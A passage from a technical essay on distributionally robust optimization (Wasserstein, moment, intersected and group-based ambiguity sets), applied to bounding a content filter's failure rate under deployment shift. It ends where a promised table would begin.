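Supporters also argue that the worst cases look more realistic. Gao and Kleywegt tested this on the newsvendor problem, with demand between 0 and 100 and equal costs for an unsold unit and a missed sale. They drew 50 or 500 observations from either a binomial distribution centred on 50 or a geometric distribution, where low demand is most common. They compared a Wasserstein ball with a ball based on Burg entropy, which is KL divergence with its arguments reversed, and chose each radius so that the ball contained the true distribution with probability above 95%.

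For binomial demand, the worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball had one peak at low demand and one at high demand, with smooth tails. The worst distribution in the Burg ball had a separate spike at exactly 100, which was very large with 50 observations. The spike was at 100 only because the range stops there, so a different cut-off would have moved it. Geometric demand gave a similar contrast.

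This is fair evidence against Burg entropy, but weaker evidence against f-divergences in general. An ordinary KL ball could not have produced this spike, because it excludes every level of demand missing from the sample. The comparison also covers only the shape of each set's worst distribution, not what the resulting orders would cost in practice. Demand also has an obvious ground cost, since 51 is clearly closer to 50 than 100 is.

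### The Lipschitz bound and its trouble with failure rates

A loss is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$ if moving a case at cost $c$ never changes its loss by more than $Lc$. Take order 1 and set $\lambda=L$ in the dual formula. No move then raises the loss by more than it costs, so the opponent leaves every case where it is, and

$$E_Q[\ell]\le E_{\hat P}[\ell]+L\delta.$$

This is the best-known bound in the field, and computing it takes only a test result, a radius and a slope $L$. Kuhn and colleagues report that it is exact for robust logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. Li and colleagues note that $L$ is finite for the newsvendor, Huber and logistic losses.

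The loss for a failure rate usually has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when an input crosses the boundary between success and failure, and inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together.

The usual remedy is a *surrogate*, a smoother loss that never falls below the zero-one loss. One example is the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yu)$, where $u$ is the system's score and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to the right answer. If the score has the wrong sign, the hinge loss is at least 1. Its average is therefore at least the failure rate, so an upper bound on the average also bounds the failure rate. But the hinge loss also penalises narrow successes. A filter that gets every request right with $yu=0.5$ still has an average hinge loss of 0.5.

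Unlike the Lipschitz bound, the exact worst case needs no surrogate. Gao and Kleywegt show that for a zero-one loss, the opponent starts with the successful case closest to a failure, pushes it across the boundary, and repeats this with the next closest until the budget runs out. If every success lies at least $m$ from the nearest failure, a ball of order 1 and radius $\delta$ can add at most $\delta/m$ to the failure rate, which is five percentage points when $\delta=0.01$ and $m=0.2$. Computing the worst case still requires finding the nearest failure to each tested case, which is hard for a large neural network.

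Chu offers a bound that also works for losses that jump. For each distance, it takes the largest rise in loss that moving any tested case that far could cause, then uses the lowest concave curve above those values. In the example just given, this curve yields the same $\delta/m$. But if a single tested case lies right beside the boundary, the curve jumps almost at once and the bound becomes vacuous, even though the greedy calculation would hardly change.

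### A certificate that uses a verified network

For a neural network, the slope $L$ has to come from somewhere. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, take it from tools for network verification. These tools carry upper and lower limits through the network layer by layer, and so prove a limit $L_f$ on how fast its output can change with its input. If the loss changes with the output at a rate of at most $L_\ell$, the proposed certificate is

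$$E_Q[\ell]\le E_P[\ell]+\delta\,L_\ell L_f,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest Wasserstein distance allowed between the old and new inputs. For a model $f(x)=wx+b$ with hinge loss, the rise is at most $|w|\delta$, and a developer can calculate the distance between two samples of inputs without any labels for the new one.

The theorem assumes an X-shift. Gokavarapu and colleagues illustrate why this assumption is needed with a predictor that always answers 0. The predictor makes no errors while every correct answer is 0, but it is always wrong if every correct answer becomes 1, however little the inputs have moved.

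That assumption is necessary but not sufficient, because the proof also requires the outcome to have the same distribution at both ends of a move. A filter that passes every request has constant output, so $L_f=0$ and the formula allows no increase in failures at any radius. But if Change A, an X-shift, replaces harmless ordinary requests making up 4% of traffic with disguised harmful ones, the failure rate rises by four points.

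The bound holds if each input keeps its correct answer as it moves, as the worked example with $wx+b$ assumes. It then covers harmful requests that are still harmful after people reword them, but not a change in what people ask for. Covering that change requires another constant for how quickly the correct answer changes between nearby inputs. This constant depends on the requests, so analyzing the network can't supply it.

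$L_f$ is also hard to compute in practice. Gokavarapu and colleagues acknowledge that fast verification methods may give loose bounds and that exact ones can take exponential time. *TRACE* (2026) treats the global constant as intractable and instead uses a quantile of the slopes at held-out examples. The quantile is a useful diagnostic, but it doesn't bound the worst case because the slope may be steeper elsewhere.

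### Two ground costs for the same filter

Suppose the company sets the distance between an ordinary request and a disguised one at 1, and between a borderline request and either of the others at 0.5. Change A moves 4% of traffic a distance of 1, so its order-1 distance is 0.04. To measure Change B, the company must also choose how far a kind of request it has never seen is from the known kinds. The table compares two choices, with each known kind's failure rate fixed at its tested value and the new kind's at 60%.

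| | New kind nearby: 0.5 from ordinary and borderline, 1 from disguised | New kind remote: 5 from every known kind |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of Change A | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Distance of Change B | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Radius | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Changes covered | B only | A only |
| Bound on the failure rate | 1.77% | 3.09% |

With the new kind nearby, the opponent does best by turning ordinary requests into new ones, which moves each request a distance of 0.5 and raises its failure rate by 59.9 points. The budget of 0.01 is enough to move 2% of traffic, which adds 1.2 points to the overall failure rate. The result matches the failure rate after Change A only by coincidence, since Change A lies at four times the distance the budget allows. With the new kind remote, the opponent does better by turning borderline requests into disguised ones. The budget of 0.045 is exactly enough to move all the borderline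 requests, which adds 2.5 points to the overall failure rate.

Nobody would know the 60% before launch. If the company assumed that the filter always fails on the new kind of request, the first bound would rise to 2.57%, too high for the 2% certificate it wanted. The second would stay at 3.09%. A Wasserstein set can include an unseen kind of request, but someone must still supply the loss for it by testing invented examples, proving a limit on the loss's slope or assuming the worst.

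To cover both changes, a company needs a radius of 0.04 if the new kind is nearby, which gives a bound of 5.36%. If the new kind is remote, it needs a radius of 0.05, and the bound is 3.24%. The first bound is looser because the opponent only has to move ordinary traffic a short distance to reach the unseen danger. The KL ball that covered Change A alone gave a bound of 1.77%.

The order matters as much as the cost. With the new kind nearby, Change B is at a distance of 0.005 for order 1, 0.05 for order 2 and 0.5 for the infinite order. An infinite-order ball of radius 0.5 covers both changes, but it also lets every ordinary and borderline request become one of the new kind, so the bound is 59.7%. At any smaller radius, no request can change kind. The infinite order therefore suits slight changes to every input much better than large changes to a few.

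### Paying for changed outcomes

None of these balls contains Change C, and neither do the KL balls over kinds of request. The company could define the ground cost over pairs of kind and outcome, and set it to $\kappa$ for turning a success into a failure. Change C does this to 0.3% of traffic, so its distance is $0.003\kappa$, and no finite radius covers it if $\kappa$ is infinite.

With $\kappa=1$, a radius of 0.01 covers Change C and gives a bound of 1.57%. But the same radius no longer covers Change B, whose distance rises to 0.011 because the distance now counts a changed outcome as well as a changed kind for most of its requests. The bound also depends only on the overall failure rate in testing, as it did for the KL ball over kinds and outcomes.

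Some outcomes have a more natural unit of distance. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, considers a government that must use a trial from another state to decide who should join an employment programme. The outcome is earnings, so the distance is measured in money. The set covers earnings that nobody in the trial had, provided that similar people took part, and its radius stays fixed as the sample grows. On data from welfare-to-work programmes of the early 1980s, the robust rule did better in the target population than a rule that assumed people would respond as they had in the trial.

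### When nobody agrees on the distance

Choosing a distance is easy for money, demand or shades of grey, but harder for text. A ground cost that counts edits would place a sentence close to its negation, because inserting "not" adds only three letters, and far from its translation, which keeps the meaning but changes almost every letter. Behaviour is harder still, since changing one step in a sequence of actions can turn a harmless task into a theft.

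A common substitute is to measure distance between the internal features that a model computes from each input. *TRACE* does this, assuming that the features neither stretch nor shrink distances by more than a fixed factor. If the features are nearly the same for a harmless request and a harmful one, that assumption fails, and a small distance in features no longer means a small change in the request. Another approach is to fit the distance to data, as in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025).

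Supporters can reply that a company still makes a choice when it declines to choose a distance. Total variation treats a typing error and a completely new request as equally large moves, which few people would defend as a description of language. This is a good reason to use some notion of closeness, but it doesn't settle which one the company should use. Both ground costs in the table are defensible before launch, and they cover different changes. A radius for texts therefore means little until the company also publishes examples of changes inside and outside it.

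### Impossible data in the ball

The ball may also contain data that could never occur. Gao and Kleywegt give an example in which every nominal outcome is 0 and the loss is the amount by which an outcome exceeds a positive threshold. With order 1 and a radius of 1, the opponent can move a thousandth of the probability 1,000 units away, or a millionth of it a million units away. Moving less probability farther brings the expected loss closer to its worst-case value, but no distribution reaches that value. Order 2 removes this incentive to move probability ever farther, because a thousandth of it can then move only about 32 units.

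The worst case can also depend on a single observation. In an example from *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026), the worst-case distribution uses the whole budget to move half of one data point's probability and leaves the rest of the sample unchanged. If that point were a recording error, the bound would depend on the error.

A certificate remains true if the ambiguity set includes impossible data, but those data can raise the bound and perhaps make the system overcautious. The designer can exclude them by restricting the possible outcomes or by assigning some moves an infinite distance. For text, however, someone would have to describe which messages a person might plausibly send, and excluding the rest would not tighten a Lipschitz bound that uses a global constant.

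## The case for sets that fix averages and spread

A moment set limits only a few averages, so it needs neither a distance between requests nor a complete nominal distribution. A quantity's *moments* are the averages of its powers. The first moment is the mean, and the first two give the variance.

Kuhn and colleagues name the two simplest versions after the inequalities they reproduce. A *Markov set* contains every distribution with a given mean on a given range of outcomes. If a quantity is never negative and has mean $\mu$, it reaches a level $\tau$ above $\mu$ with probability at most $\mu/\tau$. The worst distribution puts probability $\mu/\tau$ on $\tau$ and the rest on zero. A *Chebyshev set*, like the one in Scarf's newsvendor problem, also fixes the variance, or the covariance matrix when there are several quantities.

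The mean and covariance usually come from a sample, and a Chebyshev set offers no protection if they are wrong, as *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) points out. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, therefore let both of them move. With estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$, their set contains every distribution $Q$ that satisfies

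$$(E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(E_Q[Z]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1,\qquad E_Q\big[(Z-\hat\mu)(Z-\hat\mu)^\top\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

For a single quantity, the first condition lets the mean move by up to $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ estimated standard deviations. The second caps the average squared distance from the old mean at $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance. (The sign $\preceq$ extends this cap to every weighted sum of several quantities.)

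Delage and Ye show how to choose the two slacks so that the set contains the source distribution with any desired confidence, given independent samples. Slacks chosen this way allow only for sampling error, not for drift like that in Liu and colleagues' drinking-water data.

### When averages are all that anyone has

Sometimes there are no individual records to reweight or move. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender that supplements its own loan records with noisy aggregate statistics from a credit bureau. In finance, *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* cites the view that the mean and covariance are all that anyone can reasonably extract from a series of returns. An AI company might similarly give an outside auditor the mean and spread of some score over its traffic without handing over users' messages,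 and the auditor could later check the same two numbers.

Moment sets also remove the need to guess the shape of a distribution. In *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, Loureiro and Cunis (2026) bound the probability that a moving system, such as a satellite, enters an unsafe region within a fixed time. Engineers often estimate this probability by simulating many starting states drawn from a normal distribution. Loureiro and Cunis object that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of distribution, so it isn't a robust safety criterion. They assume only some moments of the starting state, or limits on those moments, and take the worst case over all distributions that fit.

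The worst case is often easy to compute. Suppose the quadratic $q(z)=a+bz+cz^2$ is never below the loss. Every distribution in a Chebyshev set gives $q$ the same average, so

$$E_Q[\ell(Z)]\le E_Q[q(Z)]=a+b\mu+c(\mu^2+\sigma^2).$$

Finding the best bound of this kind means choosing three numbers. With several quantities, the search often becomes a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex problem that standard software solves. Delage and Ye report efficient solutions for a wide range of cost functions. In their portfolio example, the resulting policies did better under the "true" distribution of daily returns. A reader can check a bound without repeating the search by verifying that $q$ stays above the loss.

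Loureiro and Cunis extend the idea to systems that change over time, using a certificate that resembles the *barrier functions* of control theory. The certificate is a function of time and state that is never negative, never rises along a trajectory, and is at least 1 in the unsafe region. Any trajectory that enters the region must therefore have started where the function was at least 1, so the probability of entering is at most the function's average over the starting states. If the function is a polynomial, the moments determine that average.

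### The price of not knowing the shape

How much does it cost to assume only a mean and a variance? Let $Z$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and consider the probability that it reaches some level $v>0$. The quadratic $\big((1+vz)/(1+v^2)\big)^2$ is never negative and is at least 1 whenever $z\ge v$, so its average bounds that probability:

$$P(Z\ge v)\le\frac{E\big[(1+vZ)^2\big]}{(1+v^2)^2}=\frac{1}{1+v^2}.$$

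This is *Cantelli's inequality*, published in 1928. At three standard deviations above the mean, the bound is 10%, while the probability for a normal distribution is 0.135%. No better bound is possible without a further assumption, because a distribution with probability 10% on the value 3 and 90% on $-1/3$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and attains the bound exactly. For the bound to fall to 0.135%, the unsafe level would have to be about 27 standard deviations above the mean.

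Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, work out how much an assumption about shape would help. At three standard deviations their formulas give these bounds:

| Assumption beyond the mean and variance | Highest probability of reaching three standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
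| Symmetric | 5.6% |
| Single peak | 4.4% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 2.5% |
| Normal | 0.135% |

Ion and colleagues consider it realistic to assume a single-peaked distribution in several applications, including industrial quality control. They also give an example where this assumption is enough to be useful. Suppose two groups have normally distributed test scores, far enough apart that a random member of one outscores a random member of the other 99.97% of the time. If we know only that the difference between the two scores has the same mean and variance as before and a single-peaked distribution, the probability is still at least 96.6%.

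This assumption is riskier for deployment shift. A new method of attack could well produce a separate cluster of unusual inputs, which would add a second peak to the distribution. A set restricted to single-peaked distributions would then exclude the shift the company most wanted to cover.

### A score that misses the new kind

Suppose the company gives each request a disguise score of 0 if it is ordinary, 0.5 if borderline and 1 if disguised. In the test, the scores have a mean of 0.055 and a variance of 0.0295. The new kind of request also scores 0, because the score detects only familiar forms of disguise. As before, the known kinds keep their tested failure rates, and the filter fails on 60% of the new kind.

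Change B replaces ordinary requests with new ones that have the same score, so the mean and variance stay the same. The moment set therefore covers Change B with no slack, which no KL ball around the test mix could do. But it also covers far worse changes. With only three possible scores, the mean and variance determine how much traffic has each score, and 90% must score 0. The set doesn't limit how that 90% divides between ordinary and new requests. If all of it is new, the filter fails on 54.5% of requests, so the certificate's bound is vacuous.

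Change A raises the mean score by 0.04, so a set must allow some slack in the mean to cover it. Delage and Ye's set covers it only if $\gamma_1$ is at least 0.054 and $\gamma_2$ is at least 2.21. At those values the bound is 59.6%, almost the failure rate for traffic made up entirely of the new kind.

The score is the main problem. If the set excludes the new kind, the same slack gives a bound of 2.18%, not much above the 1.77% of the KL ball that covers Change A. If the score did register the new kind and put it at 0.5, Change B would need a little slack ($\gamma_1=0.0008$ and $\gamma_2=1.07$), and the smallest set containing Change B would have a bound of 7.3%, which is still loose but much tighter than 54.5%.

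Change C leaves every score as it was, but it changes a failure rate that the set holds fixed, so the set does not cover it. If the company let the outcomes vary and limited only the score, the set would contain Change C, but it would also contain a distribution in which every request fails.

### More data do not shrink the set

A moment set does not shrink to a single distribution as the sample grows, as a ball around the nominal distribution can. $\gamma_1$ can fall towards 0 and $\gamma_2$ towards 1, but the set still contains every distribution with the right mean and variance. Blanchet and colleagues regard this as the set's main statistical defect, since many of those distributions remain far from the source distribution however much data is collected. With a billion observations from a normal distribution, the Cantelli bound at three standard deviations is still 10%. The defect disappears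 if the best decision depends only on means and variances, and for a quadratic loss the bound becomes exact.

Şen and colleagues measured this effect by training a neural network to predict which credit card clients would default, using only noisy summaries of a hidden set of records. In one version, the summaries were the means, variances and covariances of the numerical features and the outcome. They compared this network with one trained on the hidden records themselves. With 2,000 records behind the summaries, the moment-based network's loss on new clients was 44.7% higher. With 18,000 it was still 24.1% higher, and most of the improvement had come by 10,000. The moments placed no limit on the categorical features, which included the clients' repayment history and held most of the predictive information. The new kind of request poses the same problem for the disguise score.

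A supporter could fairly answer the statistical complaint by saying that a set for deployment shift shouldn't shrink as test data accumulate. But someone using a ball can keep the radius fixed for the same reason and still choose how large it should be. Someone using a moment set can adjust how far the averages move, but can limit how much the distribution's shape changes around them only by adding further conditions.

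### Combining evidence from several sources

Şen and colleagues propose adding such conditions by building a separate set from each source of evidence, so that the guarantee has to hold only for distributions that lie in all the sets. Each source can have the type of set that suits its faults. They suggest an infinite-order Wasserstein ball for samples with bounded measurement error, a total variation ball for samples with outliers, and a Wasserstein ball of order 2 for samples from a somewhat different population. Published averages can supply a moment set.

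In the filter example, combining the two sets can tighten the bound. Changes A and B both lie in the moment set with enough slack for Change A, and in the Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 that places the new kind of request far from ordinary ones. The moment set alone gives a bound of 59.6% and the ball alone gives 3.24%, while their intersection gives 2.32%. The ball limits how many requests of the new kind the opponent can introduce, and the moment set limits how many requests it can disguise. If the new kind is close to ordinary requests, the Wasserstein ball that covers both changes gives 5.36%, and adding the moment set makes no difference because the opponent can turn ordinary requests into new ones without changing the score.

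According to *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025), computing the worst case over an intersection of Wasserstein balls around samples is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Known exact methods consider every combination of one data point from each source, so three sources with 100 points each produce a million combinations. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024) shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if either the number of sources or the number of uncertain quantities is fixed.

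Şen and colleagues settle for an upper bound. They divide the loss into functions $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$, one for each set $\mathcal U_k$, whose sum is never below the loss. Any $Q$ in the intersection then satisfies

$$E_Q[\ell]\le\sum_k E_Q[\lambda_k]\le\sum_k\,\sup_{Q_k\in\,\mathcal U_k}E_{Q_k}[\lambda_k].$$

Each term on the right involves only one set, so the computer can handle each set separately. In the main version, each $\lambda_k$ is a share of the loss plus linear and quadratic terms that cancel when the $\lambda_k$ are summed.

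In the credit experiment, the second source was a noisy histogram of the categorical features and the outcome. The table shows the excess loss relative to that of the network trained on the hidden records.

| Hidden records | Moments only | Histogram only | Both sets intersected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 44.7% | 57.1% | 37.8% |
| 6,000 | 31.9% | 35.2% | 18.4% |
| 18,000 | 24.1% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

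The intersection did best at every sample size, and users did not have to know in advance which summary was more informative. But the new clients came from the same dataset as the hidden records, so the result is evidence about incomplete information and not about shift.

A second experiment, closer to a real shift, uses sales data from a coffee shop. There are five reliable weeks for one product and 27 weeks for each of four others, in which Şen and colleagues multiplied some entries by four to imitate recording errors. Stock levels based on the intersection earned between 31 and 40 a day, depending on the product. Pooling all the data lost money for every product, because the inflated records outnumbered the reliable ones. Simpler methods that gave the reliable weeks half the weight came within 2 to 7 a day of the intersection, so much of the gain over pooling came from giving those weeks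 more weight.

### When the sets have nothing in common

The intersection may be empty. Two Chebyshev sets with different means never overlap, and two samples almost never have exactly the same mean. KL or chi-squared balls around two samples have no distribution in common, whatever their radii, if the samples share no data point, which is practically certain for continuous measurements. Wasserstein balls are easier to reconcile. In ordinary Euclidean space, two of them overlap exactly when their radii sum to at least the distance between their centres. With more than two sources, the analyst can pick a compromise distribution and make every ball large enough to contain it.

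A guarantee over an empty set is true but worthless, since no distribution could violate it. The upper bound above may still be finite when the intersection is empty, and Şen and colleagues warn that a finite bound is not evidence that the sets overlap. Their method detects an empty intersection only when the sets' constraints on means or second moments are incompatible. In the credit experiment, they therefore constructed a distribution that belongs to both sets. Anyone who publishes a certificate over an intersection should do the same.

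Enlarging the balls until they overlap ensures only that they share some compromise distribution, which may not be the deployment distribution. The deployment distribution has to lie in every ball, so one source with too small a radius is enough to exclude it. Each added source can tighten the bound, but it also adds an assumption that may be false. If two balls each contain the deployment distribution with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both do is only 90%.

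## The case for naming what may change

A company could exclude unwanted distributions more directly than by intersecting several sets. It could list the parts of the process behind its data that may change, limit how far each may change, and hold the rest fixed. For the filter, the two parts of that process are how often each kind of request arrives and how often the filter fails on each kind. A ball over pairs of kind and outcome limits only the combined shift, so the opponent can divide it between the two parts in whatever way does the most harm.

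Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that using a general ball around the training distribution can make models overly pessimistic, because they are trained for implausible worst cases. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives a simple example. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a KL ball of radius 1.61 ($-\ln 0.2$) contains a distribution on which it is always wrong, namely its own test errors. This is true of every classifier with that accuracy, so the result does not show which real conditions would cause failures.

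### Any mixture of known groups

*Group DRO*, the method that Sagawa and colleagues study, assumes that the data come from known groups and that only the groups' shares can change. If $P_g$ is the distribution within group $g$, the set is

$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g q_gP_g:\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_g q_g=1\Big\},\qquad \sup_{Q\in\mathcal U}E_Q[\ell]=\max_g E_{P_g}[\ell].$$

The second equation holds because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Hu and colleagues also let only the shares of categories change, but kept those shares within a divergence ball, a limit that group DRO drops.

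Sagawa and colleagues chose groups so that a misleading correlation fails in some of them. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Examples containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions, and the smallest group has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

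At first Group DRO mostly failed. Large networks fitted almost every training example, so the loss was near zero in every group and the worst-case objective had little left to improve. On CelebA, ordinary training and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group in the test data. Group DRO helped on all three datasets only once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data so closely, either by penalizing large weights much more strongly or by ending training early. The table gives test accuracy after tuning. "Equal sampling" means ordinary training that draws equally often from each group.

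| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, equal sampling | Worst group, Group DRO | Average accuracy, ordinary training | Average accuracy, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved most of the gain, so more of the benefit came from knowing the groups than from searching for a worst mixture. On MultiNLI, only the worst-case search helped. The Waterbirds result also benefited from a tuning set in which each type of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could be harder and noisier on skewed data, which a developer would normally have to use.

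The groups can be somewhat wrong and still help. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. However, a list without any substitute for gender would be a harder test, since lipstick is closely related to it.

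### Changing one decision and holding the patients fixed

Group DRO keeps the data within each group fixed, which rules out many ordinary changes. A hospital may start ordering more blood tests for the same kinds of patients, for example. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, handle this by dividing the variables into three sets. The *immutable* variables $Z$ keep their distribution, the *mutable* variables $W$ may change given $Z$, and the *dependent* variables $V$ respond to both as before:

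$$P(Z,W,V)=P(Z)\,P(W\mid Z)\,P(V\mid W,Z).$$

Only the middle factor changes. In the hospital example, $Z$ includes the patient's demographics and disease status, $W$ indicates whether a doctor ordered the test, and $V$ includes the test result.

A set that allows only X-shifts does not include a change in how tests are ordered. The order and the result are both inputs to the diagnostic model, so a new ordering policy changes both the mix of inputs and how strongly a given input indicates disease. When Subbaswamy and colleagues tried an X-shift set on a real model, the worst case had a markedly different age distribution from the hospital's. With their own set, the worst case had almost the same age distribution as the hospital's.

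The user chooses a fraction $\alpha$ of the patients to keep. The opponent selects the worst subsample of that size, but must keep the same fraction of every type of patient $Z$. Let $\mu(W,Z)$ be the average loss for given values of $W$ and $Z$, and let $h(W,Z)$, between 0 and 1, be the share of such patients that the opponent keeps. The worst case is

$$\sup_h\ \frac1\alpha E_P[h\,\mu]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E_P[h\mid Z]=\alpha .$$

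The solution keeps the patients whose expected loss is above a threshold $\eta(Z)$, which differs between types of patient. This amounts to calculating CVaR separately for each type and averaging the results. Because $\mu$ and $\eta$ are unknown, Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate them by machine learning, correct for the bias this introduces, and give a confidence interval for the result.

The method was tested on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data covered 278,947 emergency visits to Hospital A, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis, and the evaluation used 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors ordered the relevant test for 11% of patients at Hospital A and 23% at Hospital B, which had a similar patient population. At a fraction of 0.39, the worst subsample from Hospital A also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's accuracy at Hospital B was close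 to the estimated worst case for that fraction and well inside the 95% confidence interval.

This is good evidence that the calculation can describe a real shift, although both hospitals belong to one network. It is weaker evidence that the calculation can make predictions before deployment, because Subbaswamy and colleagues used Hospital B's ordering rate to pick the fraction. Someone without that rate would have had to guess the fraction.

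The smaller the worst subsample, the less closely test orders were tied to sepsis, so the model should do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest putting such findings in a "warning label" for users. But they caution that data from an emergency department cannot show how a model would perform in intensive care, because some events there never occur in an emergency department.

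### Shifts in units that experts can judge

Few doctors could say whether 0.39 is a sensible fraction. Thams and colleagues therefore describe each change by parameters with a direct meaning. In their laboratory-testing example, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. Let $Y$ be 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and let $O$ be 1 if the doctor orders a test. A shift changes the log-odds of testing:

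$$\ln\frac{P_\delta(O=1\mid Y)}{P_\delta(O=0\mid Y)}=\ln\frac{P(O=1\mid Y)}{P(O=0\mid Y)}+\delta_0+\delta_1Y.$$

Here $\delta_0$ raises or lowers testing for everyone, and $\delta_1$ changes it further for the sick. Several conditional distributions can shift at once, each with its own parameters.

The example also shows a weakness in choosing subsamples by size. For any fraction below 27%, the worst-case subsample represents a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. When parameters describe the shift, experts can see such a result and exclude it, and Thams and colleagues imagine this happening in three rounds.

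| Limits on the shift | Worst case found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Every healthy patient tested, no sick ones | 16% |
| $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| $\delta_1=0$ and $\delta_0$ between −1.05 and 1.05 | Testing falls from 73% to 49% of the sick and from 27% to 11% of the healthy | 69% |

Finding the worst parameters is hard when there are many, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss for small shifts. For a single parameter $\delta$ that changes the log-odds of $O$ equally for everyone,

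$$E_\delta[\ell]\approx E[\ell]+\delta\,E\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,O\mid Y)\big]+\frac{\delta^2}{2}E\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\epsilon^2\mid Y)\big],\qquad \epsilon=O-E[O\mid Y].$$

If the model does worse on tested patients than on untested patients with the same disease status, the first covariance is positive and more testing raises the loss. Both covariances come from the original data. Even with many parameters, the approximation is a quadratic that standard algorithms can maximise quickly.

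The main experiment used computer-generated faces, so Thams and colleagues could generate new images under any shift and measure its true effect. They trained a classifier to recognise gender and let the frequencies of eight other attributes change through 31 parameters, with a combined length of at most 2. Over 100 validation samples, the shifts found by the approximation lowered true accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Searching directly over reweighted data found less damaging shifts in 96% of the samples, with an average accuracy of 88.9%. One damaging shift raised the share of bald people among older women from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests the classifier relied on baldness as a sign of gender.

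The approximation is useful for searching, but it doesn't provide a guarantee. With a length limit of 10, it predicted 46.6% accuracy when the true accuracy was 64.8%. That error was on the cautious side, but in another simulation the approximation underestimated the loss.

### Room for movement inside each group

Naming groups also leaves each group's data fixed, and a small group may have too few examples to represent it well. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let the groups' shares vary freely and surround each group with its own infinite-order Wasserstein ball:

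$$\mathcal U=\Big\{\sum_g q_gQ_g:\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}\Big\}.$$

The ground cost is the distance between the network's internal features, and changing the label has infinite cost. The radius shrinks as the group's sample size $n_g$ grows, so the 56 waterbirds on land in the original Waterbirds data get a radius about eight times that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Like other radii that depend on sample size, this one suits sampling error better than real shift.

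Jo and colleagues tested the method by changing the smallest group between training and testing. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Smallest group in testing | Group DRO | Hierarchical set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Upright | Rotated by 90° | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterfowl | Seabirds | 91.7% | 93.7% |
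| CelebA | Without glasses | With glasses | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The CelebA gain is large compared with the variation between runs, but the gain on digits may be chance, since Group DRO's results there had a standard deviation of 8.2 points. When there was no shift within the groups, the two methods differed by about one point at most. A single Wasserstein ball with the same feature distance did worse than the hierarchical set on Waterbirds and CelebA at every radius Jo and colleagues tried, which supports naming the groups. However, higher accuracy does not prove that the photographs with glasses lay inside the set.

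Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, keep a single Wasserstein ball but give each feature its own moving cost. Their example is surveys used to predict homelessness, where rewording a question can change people's answers without changing whether they are homeless. Suppose a question has three possible answers. If experts expect 90% of answers to stay the same, a change costs 2.9, and if they expect only 50% to stay the same, it costs 0.7. Changing the label has infinite cost. The previous best method treats all features as equally likely to shift. Compared with that method, this one reduced average calibration error (the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies) by 36% on the best of many datasets, though the typical reduction was smaller.

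### Named sets for the filter

The table applies these ideas to the filter. The limits on each set are invented, but a company could state any of them in a sentence.

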